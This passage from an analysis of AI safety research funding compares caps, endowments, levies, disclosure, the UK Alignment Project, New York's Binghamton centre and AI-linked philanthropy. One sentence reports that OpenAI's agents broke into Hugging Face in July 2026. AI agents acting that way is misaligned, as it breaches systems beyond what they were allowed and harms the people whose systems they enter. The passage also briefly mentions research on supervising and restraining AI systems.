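| Cap on any payer's share | Renewal, in part | Columbia's energy centre got about 15% of its money from fossil fuel companies, and its tone is still in dispute |
| Endowment | Questions, hiring and renewal | Harvard's policy denies donors the choice of who holds a chair |
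| Money paid in advance | Renewal, until the money runs out | No direct test; Argo's closure and BP's cut show the risk of instalments |
| Arm's-length fund | Choice among proposals | The Alignment Project |
| Levy on companies | Questions and renewal, unless the law changes | California's cigarette tax pays for tobacco research; no AI example found |
| Public funding | Questions and renewal, as far as companies are concerned | The US Congress restricted money for gun research for over two decades |

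None of these arrangements gets researchers into a closed model or a company's user records.

A cap on the share of a centre's budget that any one funder may supply can shrink the budget more than the centre expects. If the cap is *c* and the other funders give *F*, the most one company can give is *F* × *c*/(1 − *c*). For example, if a centre gets $1.2 million from a company and $800,000 from everyone else, a 20% cap would limit the company to $200,000 and reduce the budget from $2 million to $1 million. The director would have to find new funders first, and the company's contribution could then grow with theirs.

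An endowment protects a centre's independence more, but it is expensive. A fund that pays out 4% a year needs $50 million to support a centre with an annual budget of $2 million. Few companies would give 25 years' budget at once, partly because they would have no influence afterwards.

Payment in advance is a cheaper version of the same idea. A company that pays a university for three years at the start can still decline to renew, but it can't cut off a student's funding halfway through. The company loses only the interest and the option of withdrawing the money early. Combined with a publication guarantee, this would protect a short programme quite well, although the company would still have chosen the subject.

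A levy on AI revenue would prevent companies from withholding money over an unwelcome paper. At 0.1% of $50 billion in revenue, it would raise $50 million a year, enough for 25 centres at $2 million each. Researchers would still benefit when AI products sold well, because the levy would raise more. Similarly, California's tobacco research programme, which the University of California runs, gets less from the cigarette tax as people smoke less.

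### Disclosure in technology research

Disclosure is the least demanding arrangement in the table, but technology researchers often fail to disclose their ties to companies. Bak-Coleman and colleagues came across many papers whose authors worked with a company or took its money without declaring a competing interest. Some authors named the company as a funder but stated that they had no competing interests. Several academics with substantial funding from a company had also edited or reviewed research that mattered to it.

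The comparison of more than a thousand people funded by Meta with 472 papers acknowledging its money is harder to interpret, because people and papers are different units.

If 1,000 recipients worked in teams of four and each team wrote two papers with Meta's money, they would have produced 500 papers, and 472 acknowledgements would mean that 94% disclosed the funding. If each recipient instead wrote two papers without another recipient as a co-author, there would be 2,000 papers, and 24% would have disclosed it. The published figures are compatible with either case.

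The two numbers also cover different sets of grants. The names come from Meta's research blog, which lists winners of open competitions but not professors who received informal grants, while a paper might acknowledge either kind of funding. Some recipients were presumably students who hadn't published yet, and the database of papers may miss some acknowledgements.

To measure disclosure properly, an investigator would have to start with the recipients, find the papers each wrote during the award and shortly afterwards, and read the funding statements. The investigator would also have to decide whether a fellowship counts as funding for everything its holder writes. Journals need to set a rule for this, since two honest authors could decide differently.

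Bak-Coleman and colleagues want journals to ask authors and reviewers about company ties several times during publication, audit past papers, and treat a failure to disclose as an ethical breach, with penalties that include mandatory retraction. They also suggest a shared database of interests, so that an honest mistake at one journal would be caught at another.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project is the clearest example in AI safety of an arm's-length fund. Companies pay into the fund and a government body runs it, which is a much stronger safeguard than disclosure.

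The institute, funded by the British government, launched the project in July 2025 with more than £15 million. The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon's cloud business AWS, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and public bodies in Britain and Canada. In February 2026 a group that included OpenAI and Microsoft added £12 million, according to UK AISI. OpenAI gave £5.6 million, about 21% of the £27 million total, so the other backers could have replaced its money by giving 26% more. The published accounts don't show how much each of the others gave, so the companies' combined share is unknown.

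Grants normally run from £50,000 to £1 million. The selection process is set out in UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and went as follows in the first round:

1. Researchers sent in a short proposal, which the institute judged on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team.
2. Each shortlisted team spent a few weeks improving its plan with a member of the institute's staff, called a research sponsor.
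3. A panel that excluded those research sponsors assessed the full applications.
4. A selection board made the final decisions.

OpenAI said in February that its money did not "influence the existing process" and only let the fund support more projects that had already passed review. This is believable because applications had closed the previous September, and the institute had planned to announce its decisions in November. The average grant is at most £450,000, so OpenAI's contribution would cover about 12 of the 60 projects. Another organisation, Renaissance Philanthropy, helps administer the money.

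The rules are less strict than OpenAI's statement might suggest. The application guidance allowed each funder in the coalition to "review and score applications according to their own criteria". The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) repeated that certain funders might add their own scoring. OpenAI joined too late for this right to matter much, but Anthropic was a backer from the start and could have used it in the first round. There is no public sign that it did. The institute could settle the matter by publishing which funders scored applications and whether any decision changed as a result.

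Publication terms are also looser than those in OpenAI's charter on research about children. The institute told applicants that restrictions would depend on the project and its source of money, and advised them to check the funder's requirements before releasing results. This advice was probably aimed mainly at start-ups, which could receive venture capital instead of a grant, but a university team would be safer with a plain right to publish. Recipients own their inventions, while the project gets a free worldwide licence that it can pass on to others, in principle including the companies that pay into the fund.

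### What a payer can still influence

A company that has no say over individual grants can still decide which fund to join. The Alignment Project looks for ways to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions, or to design systems that don't attempt them. A company that sells AI agents would benefit from either, so it has little need to interfere. This resembles industrial selection, except that the company chooses a fund whose scope suits it instead of choosing researchers.

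The companies don't appear to have written that scope. The institute's own teams drew up the research areas and deliberately favoured ones they thought AI safety researchers underrated, according to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project by UK AISI*. Many of the alignment questions concern methods for supervising systems more capable than their supervisors, because that is what the teams had been working on. The institute also accepts proposals outside its list, and its *Our priority research areas* refers applicants to lists by two frontier labs, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and by the non-profit Redwood Research for further ideas.

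Non-technical work is also eligible. One of the 60 grants went to economists studying the rules and institutions around AI systems in use. A proposal on whether a company should delay its next model might fit. But the fund asks for ways to reduce the risks of misaligned systems, so a study of teenagers' dependence on chatbots would be well outside its scope.

Companies could also gain influence through a fund's advisers. The UK AI Security Institute says that expert advisers will guide the fund's direction and research focus. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists seven of them, mostly professors. One is a research scientist at Google DeepMind, whose parent company is not among the named backers, and another is Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon, whom OpenAI appointed to its board in 2024. A third, Yoshua Bengio, founded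 LawZero, a non-profit that received one of the first grants. The institute said it would consider conflicts of interest when reviewing applications, and guiding the fund's direction need not involve choosing its grants. Even so, a rule against company seats would have excluded at least the Google DeepMind scientist, though it would not have addressed Bengio's link to a grant recipient.

A funder can also restrict how its share is spent. CIFAR, the Canadian research organisation that handled Canada's contribution of up to $1 million, said the money was specifically for Canadian research. A nationality condition is fairly harmless, but a company could similarly restrict its money to one topic.

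Renewal remains the biggest weakness. In February 2026 the government said a second round would open that summer. Later that year, the UK AI Security Institute said on the fund's home page, *The Alignment Project*, that applications were closed and a similar programme was unlikely in 2026. It gave no reason for the change, though it expects to offer other academic grants. Any professor who had planned to apply that summer had to look for funding elsewhere.

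The grants are too short to sustain a centre. The institute recommended projects of 6 to 24 months in general and 4 to 6 months for those it funded directly, and said it did not intend to fund a whole four-year doctorate. It normally pays monthly in arrears, after the team reports progress, so the university has to cover the costs first. This helps protect public money but gives researchers much less security than payment in advance.

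Pooling funds weakens a company's power over any one team. If OpenAI disliked a paper and withdrew, the fund would lose about a fifth of its money, which would hurt dozens of researchers who had nothing to do with the paper. The team that wrote it might lose nothing, because its grant could already have ended. A centre director who depends directly on OpenAI for funding would risk much more by publishing the same paper.

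### The centre at Binghamton

New York has tried to fund an AI research centre without AI companies' money. In January 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul announced a Center for AI Responsibility and Research at Binghamton University, part of the State University of New York (SUNY). A group of donors led by Tom Secunda, a Binghamton graduate and co-founder of the financial data company Bloomberg, gave $30 million, and SUNY added $25 million. SUNY's *Governor Hochul Launches the Nation's First Independent AI Research Center* (2026) called it the first independent AI research centre at an American public university.

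Hochul formally launched the centre on 10 November as the New York Center for AI Responsibility and Research. More than 80 researchers from across the state are to study AI safety and test frontier systems. Greg Morrisett of Cornell Tech and Jeannette Wing of Columbia are the interim co-directors. The researchers will stay at their own institutions and use computers supplied by Empire AI, a consortium of New York universities, according to Newsroom America's *Columbia's Jeannette Wing Named Interim Co-Director of New York's AI Safety Research* (2026).

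By the strict definition, the centre is now independent of frontier labs, but it depends on two other funders. Secunda's group gave $30 million of the $55 million, or 55%. Its share of the money for salaries is probably higher, because SUNY's $25 million is for capital spending, which normally means buildings and equipment. The group's gift would provide $3 million a year if spent over ten years, or $1.2 million a year as an endowment paying 4%. Either amount is small for a group of 80 unless their universities keep paying most of them.

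Secunda, the leading donor, also chairs the board of Empire AI, which provides the computing. Nothing suggests that he has used this position to direct the research, and as a founder of Bloomberg he has much less to lose from a bad report on a chatbot than the chatbot's maker does. But a researcher who offended him could worry about losing both funding and computing time. The university could reduce that risk by giving an outside panel control over computing time.

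The institute also depends on the state government, which could bias its research in the opposite direction from a company. SUNY's *Gov Launches New AI Research Institute* (2026) says the co-directors will assemble their researchers "at the Governor's direction". It also promoted the RAISE Act, New York's law on safety and reporting by large AI developers, and announced the opening of a portal where companies register under the law. Governor Hochul said the stakes were "too high to simply take AI companies at their word". Given this position, she would welcome evidence that frontier models are dangerous, but she might be less pleased by a study finding that the RAISE Act made no difference, or that an AI system used by a state agency was unsafe.

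The state has already attached one mild condition to its capital commitment by requiring Binghamton to make the SUNY name more prominent in its branding.

Researchers who stay at their home universities would still have their posts if the centre closed, but they also bring their existing ties to the centre. A Columbia professor with a grant from an AI company can keep it while helping to test that company's model, unless the centre forbids this. The researchers also can't use Empire AI's machines to gain access to a closed model.

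### Charities with money tied to AI shares

Some organisations refuse all company money. The AI Now Institute, which studies the social effects of AI and the power of the industry, says it accepts no corporate funding. These organisations usually get their money from charities instead, but a charity's wealth may also depend on AI companies.

Coefficient Giving, known until 2025 as Open Philanthropy, is one of the largest charitable funders of AI safety and has supported Stanford's Center for AI Safety. Facebook's co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, have supplied most of the $7 billion it has given away. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic. *2025 Letter from the CEO* (Berger, 2026) reports that the organisation directed over $1 billion in 2025. Tuna told Stanford PACS, a centre that studies philanthropy, that over $200 million of that came from other donors.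 The couple therefore still provided roughly four fifths, and if they stopped, the other donors would have to give about five times as much to maintain the total.

New donors may increasingly be people whose wealth comes from AI. In a September 2026 interview, Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, discussed an estimate that stock market listings by Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new charitable assets (Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). If the owners gave away 10% a year, donations would come to nearly $40 billion annually. Anthropic filed to go public the following month, and Fortune reported that its seven founders had each pledged to give away 80% of their equity. The estimate depends on both listings going ahead, on share prices and on people keeping their promises.

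Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argued that independent scrutiny of frontier AI was becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning that its value rises and falls with theirs. Stan's example was Redwood Research, to which the charity Coefficient had granted $36 million. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood as one of two outside groups to analyse the breach. Coefficient was therefore funding an organisation that investigated a frontier lab, while Coefficient's own future income depended partly on that lab's success.

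A hypothetical charity shows how strong the connection could be. It has $10 billion, holds 60% of it in AI companies and gives away 5% a year, or $500 million. If AI shares lose half their value and its other investments don't change, the charity is left with $7 billion and its giving falls to $350 million. A report that lowered the value of its AI shares by 1% would cost it $60 million, more than Redwood's grant.

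A charity that funds research from its shares in AI companies could support critical work for years without anyone hesitating. Research reports rarely move share prices, the charity's staff wouldn't own the shares, and they might care more about preventing a disaster than about having a larger budget. The timing of the funding is a more serious problem. An accident that made AI look dangerous could lower share prices and cut research funding just when the public most needed the research. A boom, however, would bring in more money as companies were releasing more powerful systems, when researchers could use it.

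Berger denied that Coefficient works on behalf of one company. "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, and he didn't think it had the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. He also argued that Redwood's work clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy, that government AI institutes had struggled to keep staff, and that companies shouldn't be left to regulate themselves. Coefficient was funding AI safety about ten years ago, when many people thought the subject strange, so new AI fortunes can't explain its original interest. These accounts contain no evidence that it has refused or ended a grant because of findings about Anthropic.

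Charities can weaken the tie by selling donated AI shares once the rules allow and promising researchers several years of cash. This protects grants already made, but not the donors' next gifts. Berger said he had basically no idea how much Anthropic's donors would give, because each will decide individually. No single donor may be able to close a research centre by withdrawing, but if most of the donors' wealth is in the same company, a fall in its share price could make many of them give less in the same year.
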